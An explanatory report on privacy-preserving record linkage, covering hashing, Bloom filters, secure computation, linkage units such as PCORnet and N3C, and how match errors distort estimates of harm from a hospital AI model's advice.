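The different postcode lowers the total only slightly because people often move. A total of 13.2 multiplies the odds of a match by about 9,200. If the hospital file contains 50,000 patients and Annie is one of them, the odds that any given record is hers start at 1 to 49,999. The comparison therefore raises the probability of a match to only about 16%, and a cautious linkage unit would reject it. If the provider had first changed Annie to Anna, the total would be about 24 and the probability above 99%.

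Adding the weights in this way assumes that fields agree or disagree independently. A woman who marries may change her surname and her postcode at the same time, and the method lowers her match score twice for one event.

The linkage unit can calculate these weights from codes. Keyed hashes of separate fields show whether two records agree on each field. Bloom filters also allow partial credit for values that are similar but not identical. In *Evaluation of approximate comparison methods on Bloom filters for probabilistic linkage*, Brown, Randall and colleagues (2019) estimated curves that convert a similarity score into part of the full weight. Under such a curve, Annie and Anna might get a weight between −4.3 and 6.6.

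The study *Estimating parameters for probabilistic linkage of privacy-preserved datasets* used Bloom filters for names, addresses and suburbs, and hashes for everything else. It counted a missing field as 0, meaning the field gave no evidence for or against a match.

Comparing every record with every other is slow. If 20,000 of the hospital group's patients used the assistant, checking each account against 50,000 hospital records would take a billion comparisons. Linkage units therefore usually compare only records that agree on certain details, a step called *blocking*. In the same study, two records were compared only if they shared either a birth date and sex, or a first initial and the Soundex code of the surname. A pair that meets neither condition never receives a score, however similar their other details are.

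Randall and colleagues used the weights to find which combinations of agreeing fields would score above the threshold for a match, then made a token from each combination with a keyed hash. With nine fields, 402 combinations passed, but only 41 were necessary, because if a name and birth date are enough for a match, a token that adds sex can't find any new matches. The tokens work well when fields are missing or wrong, but a slight misspelling counts as a disagreement. They also have fewer repeated patterns for an attacker to exploit than Bloom filters do.

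### Comparing values without revealing them

*Secure multiparty computation* lets several computers calculate a result together without any of them seeing the data. Suppose the hospital wants to protect the birth year 1943. It picks a random number, say 8,120, and sends it to one server, then sends another server −6,177, so that the two shares add up to 1943. Neither server can work out the year from its own share. Real systems use much larger numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, so that a share reveals nothing. To add values, each server adds up its own shares. Multiplication is harder and requires the servers to exchange scrambled intermediate results.

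Mağara, Dietrich and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Privacy-Preserving Medical Record Linkage*, used two main servers and a third that helps with the harder steps. The comparison goes as follows:

1. Each data holder turns a name into a list of 900 zeros and ones, one for each possible two-character fragment.
2. It splits the list, the birth date and the other details into shares, and sends one share of each to each main server.
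3. The servers calculate the Dice similarity of names and cities, and check whether the dates and postcodes are equal.
4. They combine the results into a weighted score, find the best candidate and compare its score with the threshold.
5. The parties entitled to the result learn whether there is a match, and none of the servers sees the names or the scores.

Because the names stay hidden throughout, the servers need no Bloom filters and see no bit patterns to exploit.

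The main drawback is speed. Mağara and colleagues compared one record with 10,000 others in 8.7 seconds, during which the servers exchanged about 335 megabytes of data. Matching two files of 10,000 records took about 24 hours. *Mainzelliste SecureEpiLinker (MainSEL)* describes an earlier two-party system, which took 256 hours on the same task. Exact matching is much faster. Mağara and colleagues cite a system that linked 10,000 records in 30 minutes by comparing hashes, but a single spelling mistake would cause it to miss a match.

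At the reported speeds, matching the hospital group's 20,000 users against 50,000 patients would take roughly a week. That seems acceptable for a single study but not for a national system with millions of people. All the tests used artificial German records with computer-generated errors, and real records may contain more unusual errors.

The method also relies on the servers following the procedure and not working together. If the two main servers pooled their shares, they could reconstruct every record, so different organisations should run them. Secure computation protects only the comparison. Once it has identified the matches, somebody still has to join the conversations to the readmissions, and the joined file needs its own protection.

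Some questions can be answered without the joined file. *Record linkage based patient intersection cardinality for rare disease studies* used secure computation to count the patients that several sites had in common. The hospital group could count the assistant's users who appear in the regional register in the same way, then judge whether a full study would be large enough to be useful.

### Matching on events instead of names

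In *CoData on Patient Record Trajectory for Linkage (DataPRinT Linkage)*, Ontario researchers Kalia, Greiver and colleagues (2022) proposed linking patient records without using names. A family doctor's records and the province's billing data describe many of the same visits. Over the years, the dates, billing codes and diagnoses form a pattern that they consider unique to each patient. Each organisation would turn the pattern into a hash and send only the hash to a trusted third party, which would report which records match.

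This would avoid the problem of Annie and Anna. But any change to the input changes a hash, so a missing visit or a corrected diagnosis would produce a different code. Kalia and colleagues describe the patterns in the two sources as "reasonably similar" but don't explain how the hashes would allow for the differences. They planned to test the method at North York General Hospital against records that were already linked, but their 2022 abstract gives no results.

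The method works only if both organisations recorded the same events, so it suits a hospital and an insurer better than a hospital and an AI company. The AI company has a record of Annie asking about her wound on a Tuesday evening, but the hospital does not. A long history of care can also identify a patient even without their name.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Errors it tolerates | What must stay secret | Whom the data holders must trust |
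|---|---|---|---|
| Shared number | Changes of name and address, but no wrong digits | The number | Whoever receives the numbers |
| Plain hash | None, beyond what cleaning removes | The codes, since there is no key | Everyone who sees the codes |
| Keyed hash of one field | None, beyond what cleaning removes | The key | Each other with the key; the linkage unit not to exploit common codes |
| Multi-field tokens | Those that the recipe anticipates | The key | Each other with the key; the linkage unit not to obtain it |
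| Bloom filters | Small differences in spelling | The key | Each other with the key; the linkage unit not to exploit bit patterns |
| Secure computation | Small differences in spelling, if the program allows for them | Each server's shares | The servers to follow the procedure and not pool their shares |
| Event patterns | Any error in a name or address; tolerance for missing events is unclear | The care histories | The third party that compares the hashes |

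For the hospital group, it looks most practical to encode names as Bloom filters and birth dates and postcodes as keyed hashes, then combine the comparisons using weights. Secure computation would protect the names better, but the group would need to find independent organisations to run the servers. In a study of a consumer chatbot, none of these methods can reliably match users to hospital records if the company has only a nickname and an email address and the hospital never recorded the email address.

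## Who does the matching, and what each party sees

Once the hospital group and its provider have coded their patients' details, someone has to compare the codes. That party learns which records belong to the same person, and it would learn far more if it also held the diagnoses or the conversations. Health researchers therefore often have a linkage unit compare the codes and someone else analyse the records. Several of their systems have matched records on millions of patients, though none was built for AI logs, and they differ in how strictly they separate the two jobs.

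### PCORnet: one team for codes, another for diagnoses

PCORnet is a US research network of hospitals, clinics and health insurers. Its members keep their own records and usually answer researchers' questions with totals. A hospital may not know about care its patients receive elsewhere, so the network wanted to find out which patients appeared in more than one member's files. Kiernan, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Establishing a framework for privacy-preserving record linkage*, describe how they tested this at four sites:

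1. Each site runs Datavant's software on its own computers. The software turns names, birth dates and other identifiers into tokens and encrypts them with a key specific to that site, so a thief could not match one site's stolen tokens to another's.
2. The site encrypts the tokens again for the journey to PCORnet's coordinating centre.
3. A team at the Duke Clinical Research Institute converts all the tokens to a common scheme and looks for matches. It sees tokens and a reference number for each record, but no names or diagnoses.
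4. Duke sends a team at the Harvard Pilgrim Health Care Institute a list showing which reference numbers belong together. The list contains no tokens.
5. The sites send Harvard Pilgrim each patient's age group, sex and race under the same reference numbers, and Harvard Pilgrim joins them.

Datavant received no patient data. Duke and Harvard Pilgrim are separate institutions, but their teams work for the same coordinating centre, so the arrangement depends on the teams not pooling their data. Splitting the work also saved time and money, because each team's file counted as de-identified under US health privacy law, and a file with both tokens and patient details would have needed a new expert assessment.

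The four sites together had 3,111,792 patient records, which matching reduced to 3,108,515 people. The full network had much more overlap. *Assessing the impact of privacy-preserving record linkage on record overlap* (Marsolo, Kiernan and colleagues) reports that 61 data holders had about 170 million records, which the software assigned to almost 139 million people. About 82% of these people had records with only one holder.

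Most pairs of holders shared few or no patients. Nearly all the large overlaps were between neighbouring health systems, or between a health system and an insurer that covered many of its patients. At five sites in one regional network, between 12% and 22% of patients were also in a national insurer's files, but each site's shared patients made up less than 2% of the insurer's members. A consumer chatbot company would probably see a similar imbalance if it matched its users to one hospital's patients. Most of its users would be irrelevant to the study, but it would have to send codes for all of them unless it could first narrow the list, for example by region.

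Harvard Pilgrim could compare hospital records alone with combined hospital and insurance records for about 3.1 million patients. Adding the insurance records raised the share with recorded depression from 6.0% to 16.5%, and the share with recorded heart failure from 2.6% to 5.6%. A study using only the hospital records would have missed more than half of the cases of each condition. But Marsolo and colleagues did not check the matches against patients' charts, so false matches may account for part of the increase.

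Hiding the identifiers from Duke also hid some data errors. Several members had filled in dummy Social Security numbers for many patients. Someone reading the original files would probably have noticed, but Duke saw only identical tokens. The software grouped these patients into huge false clusters and slowed from tens of thousands of records per second to tens. The team had planned to accept any match on a Social Security number, but instead required most of a patient's available tokens to agree.

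### A broker between hospitals and researchers

The National COVID Cohort Collaborative (N3C), since renamed the National Clinical Cohort Collaborative, gathers medical records from hospitals in one place. The records have no names but include real dates and full zip codes. The National Center for Advancing Translational Sciences (NCATS), part of the US National Institutes of Health, set up N3C during the pandemic.

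They send their tokens to a different organisation, the Regenstrief Institute in Indiana. N3C calls Regenstrief its "linkage honest broker", which is another name for a linkage unit. As Tachinardi, Grannis and colleagues explain in *Privacy-preserving record linkage across disparate institutions and datasets*, Regenstrief compares the tokens and produces a map of which records belong together. N3C's data enclave can use the map only for purposes that its rules allow. NCATS's *N3C Community Forum* (2026) sets out who now runs each part:

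| Party | Identifiers | Codes | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each hospital | Its own patients' | Its own | Its own |
| Regenstrief, which does the matching | None | Tokens from every participating hospital | None, though it knows where each token came from and what kind of data it belongs to |
| Axle Informatics, which prepares the data | No names, but dates and zip codes | The map of matching records | Those from every hospital |
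| Researchers, in an environment run by Palantir | No names | None needed | The part approved for their project |

Researchers can't take individual records out of the environment. Staff review their results first, and only totals and other aggregates may leave.

The separation is less clear in N3C's rules. N3C (2021) states that only the broker holds tokens, but it also tells hospitals to include tokens with the medical records they send, so that duplicates can be removed. If hospitals do this, the party that holds the records also holds the tokens, which the broker was supposed to prevent.

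By March 2023, Regenstrief had received tokens for about 9.5 million patients from 35 sites and had found 135,037 matches. By then, 77 institutions had contributed medical records, so fewer than half had sent tokens. Linkage was voluntary, and hospitals that joined had to accept the removal of duplicates but could refuse links to outside data. *Augmenting the National COVID Cohort Collaborative (N3C) Dataset with Medicare and Medicaid*, a 2023 presentation, reports matches to the two public insurance programmes for 359,096 of N3C's 20.9 million patients, or 1.7%. The share was low partly because only 22 sites had agreed to the link, but many patients would also have had other insurance.

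No single party can easily check a match from start to finish. Regenstrief can examine the tokens but not the medical histories. The people who assemble the records can tell whether a history is plausible, but they can't see why the tokens matched. N3C therefore has to assess linkage quality in two separate processes, as *Implementing Linkage Quality Assessments in Large-Scale Privacy Preserving Infrastructure* (Gersing, Phua and colleagues, 2024) describes.

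A contract renegotiation can also stop the work. According to NCATS's *N3C Getting Restarted Guide* (2026), N3C went offline on 27 September 2025 while the US health department renegotiated what it paid for technology platforms. NCATS says the data stayed secure and the pause was unrelated to N3C's performance. When the enclave reopened in 2026, researchers had to resubmit their projects and rebuild intermediate files, and N3C no longer accepted new COVID data. A team following patients for years could have lost months of work and all later outcomes.

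### VICORI: a data holder does the matching

England's Virtual Cardio-Oncology Research Initiative (VICORI) has no separate linkage unit. It studies people with both cancer and heart disease, using a national cancer registry and six national audits of heart care. Every patient in the National Health Service (NHS) has a ten-digit number, so matching is simpler than in the United States.

*Data Resource Profile* (Sweeting, Oliver-Williams and colleagues, 2021) describes the process. The institute that runs the heart audits hashes each NHS number with a *salt*, a random string that works here like a shared secret key. It sends the hashed numbers and the heart records to Public Health England, which held the cancer registry at the time. Public Health England hashes its own patients' NHS numbers with the same salt, joins the two files and gives researchers a version without names, addresses or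 NHS numbers. It also removes other data that could identify someone, such as the records of men with breast cancer.

The cancer registry covered 5.7 million patients, and 390,000 of them also appeared in at least one heart audit. Sweeting and colleagues list linkage errors as a possible weakness, even though they had a unique number to match on.

Public Health England saw much more than Duke or Regenstrief did. It held the cancer patients' identities, the salt and the medical details from both sides, and it had permission to re-identify the cancer patients. The heart patients without cancer were supposed to stay anonymous, but a computer can hash every possible ten-digit number, so anyone with the salt could in principle work out their NHS numbers. Their anonymity therefore depended on Public Health England following its rules, which may be acceptable for a public body that already guards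 a national cancer registry. If the hospital group's provider did the matching in the same way, it would receive the group's readmission records and could work out which of its users they described.

### Two US agencies and a ten-month agreement

Even public bodies with experience of confidential data can take a long time to agree on a data linkage. Between 2023 and 2025, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) and the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) linked two surveys for the first time. NCSES surveys everyone who earns a research doctorate in the United States, and NCHS asks a sample of the population about their health. *Utilizing Privacy Preserving Record Linkage (PPRL) to Link Data* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2025) describes the project, which used a commercial tool from HealthVerity.

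Each agency divided its data into two files. One held names and other identifiers, and the other held the survey answers. Both had the same row numbers, so an analyst could put them back together later.

The agencies hashed the identifiers on their own computers and sent the hashes to HealthVerity. A cloud company had generated the salt, which HealthVerity could not access. HealthVerity's software looked for each person on a coded master list that covers most of the US population and gave the person's row an ID from that list, rather than comparing the two surveys directly. If a row in the health survey and a row in the doctorate survey had the same ID, they were presumed to belong to the same person.

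HealthVerity returned the IDs and row numbers to a secure facility. The survey answers went there without passing through HealthVerity. Analysts from Mathematica, a research company, joined everything inside the facility. HealthVerity had to delete the project data within 30 days of delivery.

The data-sharing agreement took about ten months. Lawyers, confidentiality officers, statisticians and security staff had to review it. HealthVerity's software already had a federal security authorisation for work with another agency, but NCSES needed its own. Negotiating the software licences took about four more months. NCHS later had to replace its planned file-transfer method because its parent organisation, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, no longer allowed it.

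HealthVerity assigned IDs to 92.9% of the 827,558 rows it processed, meaning that those rows either matched the master list or received a new entry on it. This percentage does not measure how many people appeared in both surveys. Meyer and colleagues give no figure for that overlap, and report only that fewer health survey participants matched the doctorate data than they had expected, which limited what Mathematica could analyse.

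Part of the explanation may be that the doctorate data began in 2012, so a participant who had earned a doctorate in 1995 could not match. Comparing the two surveys' dates and age groups beforehand might have revealed the problem. Another possible explanation is that the agencies had supplied alternative versions of some people's names, and many of these people received more than one ID. This was harder to investigate because the hashes were gone by the time Mathematica noticed the extra IDs.

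Meyer and colleagues, who work for the two companies that carried out the project, call it a resounding success. They showed that two agencies could join their data without exchanging names, but it is much less certain whether the joined file was good enough for research. They recommend checking data quality before destroying the hashes, which means keeping sensitive data for longer. They also acknowledge that commercial tools can be expensive and that vendors may not reveal how the matching works. Gavin and colleagues list several free alternatives, but someone with the right skills has to run them.

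### A drug company holds the exposure

In all these systems, hospitals, health insurers or public bodies held both sets of data being matched. Pfizer was closer to the position of an AI provider in its study of tafamidis, a drug for a rare heart disease. Pfizer runs a programme that gives the drug free to patients who can't afford it. Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, has no record of those prescriptions.

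Chung, Cantu and colleagues (2024), in *Adherence and persistence to tafamidis treatment among Medicare beneficiaries*, used Datavant tokens to match patients in Pfizer's programme to Medicare data. They required eight tokens to agree and matched 81% of the patients who had tokens. Of the 7,554 people in the final study, 35% had received tafamidis only from Pfizer's programme and would have looked untreated in Medicare's data alone.

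A study that compared treated and untreated patients in Medicare's data would therefore have counted many users of the drug as untreated. A hospital would make the same mistake if it counted patients as unexposed to AI because they had not opened its own assistant, when some had asked ChatGPT about their symptoms.

The study measured how regularly patients took the drug, not whether it harmed them, and Pfizer employed most of the researchers. Still, it shows that a company can match its own record of who received a product to a public body's health data. Pfizer's programme had patients' addresses and other details because it had to send them medicine, but few chatbot companies know as much about their users.

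### When the records stay put

Sentinel, the drug-safety system of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), leaves most patient records with the insurers and other organisations that hold them. These data holders convert their records to a common format. Sentinel's coordinating centre sends them all the same program, and they run it on their own computers. They return results such as the number of people who started a drug and the number who later had a stroke, and the centre combines the results.

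This approach can support regression models as well as simple counts, so an analysis can adjust for age and other differences between patients. *Privacy-protecting, reliable response data discovery using COVID-19 patient observations* describes how researchers built such a model across a network of 12 health systems with 202 hospitals, without gathering the individual records in one place.

Both systems work because each data holder has records of both the treatment and the outcome for its own patients. An insurer that paid for Anna Berg's medicine and for her hospital stay can count her as a patient who took the drug and had a stroke. If she changed insurers in between, the first would count her as a patient who took the drug and had no stroke, and the second would count her as a stroke patient who never took the drug. Marsolo and colleagues note that American patients change health plans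 fairly often, perhaps every three years.

Suppose an AI provider reports that its assistant advised 2,000 patients to wait, and a hospital register reports that 5,000 of the hospital group's 50,000 patients came back within 30 days. Anywhere from none to all of the 2,000 could be among those who came back. Asking both organisations more questions would not help unless they could first work out which of their records describe the same people.

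Even insurers sometimes need records that others hold, for example because their own files may not show a death or its cause. *Developing a Standardized and Reusable Method to Link Distributed Health Plan Databases* (Fuller, Hua and colleagues, 2020), co-written by FDA staff, describes a plan to link several health plans' databases to the National Death Index. PCORnet likewise leaves most records with its members, but it added tokens for questions that no member could answer alone. It was still expanding in 2026, according to Cohen and Dolor (2026).

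### Advertising has the same split

Advertisers have dealt with a similar problem for years. A platform such as Google knows who saw an ad, a shop knows who bought the product, and neither wants to give the other its list.

Google released one solution, Private Join and Compute, as open-source code in 2019. Suppose Google has a list of people who saw a shoe ad, and the shop has a list of buyers with the amount each one spent:

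1. Google scrambles the identifiers on its list with a secret key and sends them to the shop. The shop scrambles them again with its own key and returns them in random order.
2. The shop scrambles its buyers' identifiers and sends them to Google with the amounts, which it has encrypted in a way that lets Google add them up without reading them.
3. Google scrambles the buyers' identifiers a second time. The order of the two keys makes no difference, so a person on both lists now has the same code on each.
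4. Google counts the codes that appear on both lists, adds up the encrypted amounts that go with them, and sends the total to the shop, which decrypts it.

The companies learn how many people saw the ad and bought shoes, and how much they spent altogether, but not who they were. The result doesn't show whether the ad worked, since some of the buyers would have bought the shoes anyway.

In a *lift* test, Meta withholds an ad from a randomly chosen group of users and compares their purchases with everyone else's. The advertiser normally sends its purchase records to Meta, which matches them to users. In 2020, Meta began testing private lift measurement, in which the two companies used secure multiparty computation instead. This was meant to reveal total purchases in each group without showing Meta who had bought something or showing the advertiser who had seen the ad.

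It is unclear whether either system is still in service. Google and Meta have both released code for their systems, but code can stay online after a service has closed. In 2024, Google introduced a different method, confidential matching, which processes advertisers' customer lists inside protected hardware. OpenAI's advertising tool is simpler because OpenAI does the matching itself.

A lift test is a randomised trial in which one company controls the exposure and another records the outcome. Totals are enough because people were randomly assigned to see the ad, and would also be enough if the hospital group randomised access to its assistant. But to study advice to wait, the doctors would have to compare patients with similar symptoms, which they can't do with a single count and a single sum.

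A platform can sell more ads if it can show that they work, so it has good reason to pay for the measurement. An AI provider has much less to gain from measuring harm.

### What hospitals had in place beforehand

PCORnet's members had already put their records into a common format, which they refreshed every quarter and checked for errors, so a query about heart failure could run at 61 data holders without being translated for each one. The hospital group and the regional register probably have something similar for admissions, but AI providers have no common way to record what an assistant advised. If one provider labels "see your doctor on Monday" as advice to wait and another labels it as advice to seek care, a study of both assistants could count the same advice as opposite exposures.

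PCORnet also had a standing agreement that covered transfers from every member, and a single research protocol for the overlap study. Only one of the 61 partners had to put the study through a full ethics review. Before the network adopted a common tool, a national insurer joining a new linkage often spent months on security, contract and data reviews. NCSES and NCHS had no agreement at the start and took ten months to reach one, even though both are federal statistical agencies. An AI company and a hospital would have less in common, so their agreement could take longer.

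They would also need an operator that both sides trust. Regenstrief had years of experience matching patient records and worked under a contract from a government agency. In the study of ChatGPT users' occupations, an outside vendor held the job data, but only for one company's research. People also trusted N3C because it limited what anyone could do with the data. Its rules allow linked records to be used for scientific research but not to measure hospitals' performance or medical errors. AI companies might ask for similar protection before joining, and a rule against measuring their products' errors would exclude the doctors' study.

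## Measuring match errors and their effect on the estimated harm

Suppose the hospital group and its provider find an operator they both trust, and the linkage unit matches 18,000 of the assistant's 20,000 users to discharged patients. The *match rate* is 90%, but some of those matches may be wrong, and the 2,000 unmatched users may differ from the matched ones. Either problem can hide real harm or make a harmless assistant look dangerous.

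### Precision and recall

*Precision* is the share of reported matches that are correct. *Recall* is the share of true pairs that the linkage unit found. If all 20,000 users are on the hospital's discharge list, and 17,820 of the 18,000 matches are correct, then

precision = 17,820 / 18,000 = 99%

recall = 17,820 / 20,000 = 89.1%

Medical papers often call these positive predictive value and sensitivity. Some also report *specificity*, the share of non-matching pairs that the linkage unit leaves unlinked, but it is nearly always very high. In almost all of the billion possible user-patient pairs, the user and the patient are different people, so a specificity of 99.9999% would still allow about 1,000 false matches.

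A linkage unit that requires closer agreement between records makes fewer false matches but misses more true ones. Bell, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of an XGBoost-based privacy preserving record linkage system*, measured this trade-off at two Los Angeles health systems. Datavant's software coded patients' details and scored each possible pair of records from 0 to 100. The researchers tested three cut-off scores on 849,157 patients and compared the results with those of Care Everywhere, a system the hospitals already used, which compares names, birth dates and contact details directly.

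| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Coded, cut-off 98 | 100% | 30.6% |
| Coded, cut-off 95 | 99.4% | 92.2% |
| Coded, cut-off 90 | 98.7% | 96.8% |
| Care Everywhere, not coded | 99.6% | 61.5% |

To estimate precision, two reviewers looked up the people behind a random sample of pairs. They examined 1,173 pairs and left out 58 that they could not decide on. The recall figures are probably too high because the researchers had no list of all true pairs. They counted only those that Care Everywhere or the loosest cut-off had found, so patients whom both systems missed did not lower either system's recall.

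High average precision can also hide how unreliable the weakest matches are. Lowering the cut-off from 95 to 90 barely changed overall precision. But among the pairs this added that Care Everywhere had not found, 18% of those the reviewers could judge were false.

At the middle cut-off, coded matching found 50% more of the true pairs than Care Everywhere did, mainly because it used Social Security numbers, which the hospitals had kept out of Care Everywhere to protect privacy. The coding itself did not improve the matching. AI providers rarely have Social Security numbers, so they should expect lower recall.

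Earlier tests had mixed results too. Bell and colleagues describe one that matched clinical study participants to hospital records with 99.9% precision and 95.7% recall. Another, which matched hospital records to Medicaid claims in Florida, had 97.3% precision and 75.5% recall. A third test, for duplicate patients within one health system, had recall ranging from 23% to 91% depending on the matching rule.

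A systematic review that Bell and colleagues cite found only five studies from January 2013 to mid-June 2023 that measured the accuracy of coded matching in health data. All five used fixed rules about which codes must agree, so the review has no results for methods that add up match weights. Codes made from names and birth dates had precision above 95% but lower recall, probably because people misspell or change their names. Codes made from Social Security numbers were also precise, but their recall varied because many records lacked the number. Studies that accepted a match on any one of several codes achieved both high precision and high recall. The evidence comes from health-related records, and the details people type into a chatbot account may be less reliable.

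### Checking matches when nobody may read the names

Harron, Dibben and colleagues (2017) point out in *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research* that separating the matching from the analysis can hide mistakes, and that coding makes any error in the original details permanent. Evaluators can still check the matches in several ways.

Evaluators can measure match errors by running the same matching method on a subset of records whose true matches they already know. *A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data* (Harron, Doidge and colleagues, 2017) reports such a test on English hospital records of mothers and babies. The method matched the records without names, using details such as the hospital, the mother's age and the length of the pregnancy. Another study had collected the national health numbers of both mother and baby at 15 maternity units, which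 identified the right mother for 72,817 babies. The method had matched 71,884 of these babies to the right mother, 636 to the wrong one and 297 to nobody, so its precision was 99.1% and its recall 98.7%. These figures may slightly overstate the method's accuracy, because the records from these units seemed better than average.

The hospital group could create a subset like this by asking some new users for their hospital number. But patients who have the number to hand may also be the ones who type their names carefully.

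Sometimes evaluators know only that certain people should or should not have a match. *Assessing data linkage quality in cohort studies* (Harron, Doidge and Goldstein, 2020) describes a study by Moore and colleagues that matched prisoners to a register of deaths. Of 311 people known to have died in prison, the matching found 275 (88.4%). Of 7,558 people known to be alive, it wrongly matched 23 (0.3%) to a death record.

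Even a false-match rate of 0.3% matters when the outcome is rare. If 100 people in a group of 10,000 had died, matching with these error rates would find about 88 of the deaths and wrongly link about 30 survivors to someone else's death record, so about a quarter of the deaths in the joined file would be false.

**Comparing matched and unmatched people.** This comparison is useful only if everyone in one of the files should have a match. Every user of the assistant had left hospital, so every user should match the discharge list. If the unmatched users are mostly old, or mostly from one hospital, the doctors know to expect more missed matches in that group. They would learn little by comparing users who match a file of readmissions with users who don't, because most of the second group stayed well.

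In the mother-and-baby study, pregnancy length was missing for 12% of correctly matched babies and 80% of unmatched ones. In large files, even trivial differences can be statistically significant, so Harron and colleagues recommend dividing the difference between the two groups by its standard deviation. They treat 0.2 as a small difference and 0.8 as a large one.

Analysts can find some false matches without names by looking for impossible histories, such as a man who has a caesarean or a patient admitted to hospital after dying. If a user writes from home about a healing wound while the linked record places her in intensive care, the conversation and the record probably belong to different people.

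Most false matches look plausible, so counting the obvious clashes gives only a minimum. Analysts can sometimes estimate the total from that count. If 5% of randomly paired records would clash obviously, and false matches resemble random pairs, then analysts who find 10 clashes can estimate that there are about 200 false matches. This method fails if the linkage unit has already deleted odd-looking matches during its own checks, as linkage units often do.

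**Clerical review with gradual disclosure.** People are good at recognising that Beth and Elizabeth may be the same person, but they normally need to read the names. Kum, Ragan and colleagues, in *Privacy-by-design*, tested software that reveals as little as possible. Reviewers first see symbols that mark where two records agree or differ, along with how common each name is. They can click to reveal part of a name or date, then more if they still can't decide. A running score rises as they reveal more, especially for rare names, and the project's manager can cap it.

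Twelve reviewers used the software in two real projects, one with hospital records and one with patient-provided data. They confirmed 232 of the 303 pairs that automatic matching had left uncertain in the first project, and 84 of 187 in the second, using about 30% of the available identifying information. The projects show that reviewers can work this way, but nobody could measure how often they were wrong because there was no list of correct matches.

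The software also needs the original details from both sides. For the hospital group, someone would have to receive names that the coding was meant to keep apart, though perhaps only for a few hundred doubtful pairs.

Analysts can repeat the study with stricter and looser cut-offs for accepting a match to see whether the estimated harm changes. To do this, they need the linkage unit to send the match weight for each pair, which reveals nothing about who the people are. If the estimate stays the same across cut-offs, match errors are less likely to explain it, but they can't be ruled out because every cut-off lets in some errors.

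### How errors enter the analysis

Doidge and Harron (2019) explain in *Reflections on modern methods* that how much a match error distorts the results depends on what a match means in the study. Suppose the doctors match the assistant's users directly to a file of readmissions, counting anyone who matches as readmitted and everyone else as having stayed well. A missed match then hides a readmission, and a false match can add one that never happened. These errors are called *misclassification* because they put people in the wrong category.

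The exposure can be misclassified in the same way. Suppose the doctors start with 50,000 discharged patients and count everyone without a matching account as a non-user. The patients actually include 20,000 users, 2% of whom come back, and 30,000 non-users, 1% of whom come back. If the matching misses a random 2,000 users, they are counted as non-users and raise that group's rate to 1.06%. The ratio between the two rates falls from 2 to 1.88.

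The doctors could instead match users to the full discharge list, which records whether each patient came back. A missed match would then leave the outcome blank, creating *missing data*. This is safer because the doctors can count the blanks and see who has them, whereas they can't detect a missed match that looks like good health.

Researchers often drop people with missing values, which can create *selection bias*. The same bias can arise when a study includes only people whose records match. Doidge and Harron give the example of a study of blood clots after long flights that included only passengers who also had a hospital record. Dropping people at random makes a study smaller but doesn't bias its estimate. The estimate can be biased if the chance of being dropped depends on both the exposure and the outcome.

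Finally, errors can split one person into two or merge two people into one. If Anna Berg signed up again on a new phone, the study may count her as two users, one who was readmitted and one who stayed well. If the hospital merges the records of two women called Anna Berg, the second woman's first admission may look like the first woman's readmission. Readmission studies are especially prone to these errors because they have to combine several records of the same person.

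Some match errors don't change the estimated harm. If Anna came back twice within 30 days and the linkage misses one of those admissions, she is still correctly counted as readmitted. A false match between two patients who weren't readmitted also doesn't change the readmission rate.

### When errors cancel and when they don't

Suppose the doctors study readmissions for infected wounds. They compare patients who received the assistant's advice to wait with similar patients who received its advice to seek care. The true risk is 2% in the first group and 1% in the second, so advice to wait doubles the risk and causes one extra readmission per 100 patients.

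| What the matching does | Told to wait | Told to seek care | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every readmission | 2.0% | 1.0% | 2.00 | 1.00 point |
| Finds 90% in both groups | 1.8% | 0.9% | 2.00 | 0.90 points |
| Finds 80% in the first group and 95% in the second | 1.6% | 0.95% | 1.68 | 0.65 points |
| Finds 95% in the first group and 80% in the second | 1.9% | 0.8% | 2.38 | 1.10 points |
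| Finds 90% in both and adds false readmissions to 0.2% of each group | 2.0% | 1.1% | 1.82 | 0.90 points |

If the matching finds 90% of readmissions in both groups, the ratio of their readmission rates is still right. But the doctors would report 90 extra readmissions per 10,000 patients when there were really 100. A regulator would care about the number of extra readmissions when deciding whether the harm justifies withdrawing the assistant.

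Unequal recall is more dangerous because it changes the ratio, in either direction. If the matching finds 80% of readmissions among patients told to wait and 95% among the others, the estimate understates the harm. If the two figures are reversed, the estimate overstates the harm, and advice to wait would look 19% riskier even if the true risk were 1% in both groups.

Recall could easily differ between the groups. For example, the assistant might more often tell people to wait when they describe their symptoms in broken English. If hospital clerks also tend to misspell those people's names, the matching would miss a larger share of readmissions in the group told to wait.

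False readmissions usually pull the ratio towards 1, because the same number of them raises the measured risk by a larger proportion in the group with fewer real ones. Adding 0.2 percentage points increases a risk of 0.9% by more than a fifth but a risk of 1.8% by only a ninth. This distortion is largest for rare outcomes. If the true risks had been 20% and 10%, the same errors would have given a ratio of 1.98 instead of 1.82.

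The doctors may therefore prefer different cut-offs for different purposes. If false matches are rare and recall is equal, a strict cut-off gives a sound ratio even if it finds only a third of the readmissions, though chance would affect the estimate more because it uses fewer events. To count how many people came to harm, they need higher recall.

### What happened in real data

Harron, Wade and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating bias due to data linkage error in electronic healthcare records*, tested these effects using data on bloodstream infections among children in intensive care at two English hospitals. Using reliable identifiers, checked by hand, they found that 1,496 of 20,924 admissions had an infection. They then removed the names and patient numbers and matched again using only sex, date of birth and the Soundex code of the surname. A company that holds little more than a name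 and a birth date would be matching on similar data.

With standard matching, the number of infections fell by 12%, to 1,316. The gap between the two hospitals' infection rates, adjusted for differences between their patients, shrank by more, from 4.5 to 3.1 infections per 1,000 days of care.

They also ran simulations with controlled errors. In the hardest set, 1,000 of 10,000 admissions had an infection, 10% of records had a wrong identifier and 10% had a missing one. Standard matching picked the candidate with the highest weight. The alternative, *prior-informed imputation*, used the match probabilities to fill in uncertain infections.

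| Where the identifier errors fell | Infections counted by standard matching (truth: 1,000) | Difference between hospitals, standard matching (truth: 5.5) | Difference, prior-informed imputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 869 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Five times as often at one hospital | 886 | 10.9 | 11.7 |
| Five times as often in records of children with an infection in intensive care | 364 | 1.9 | 3.4 |

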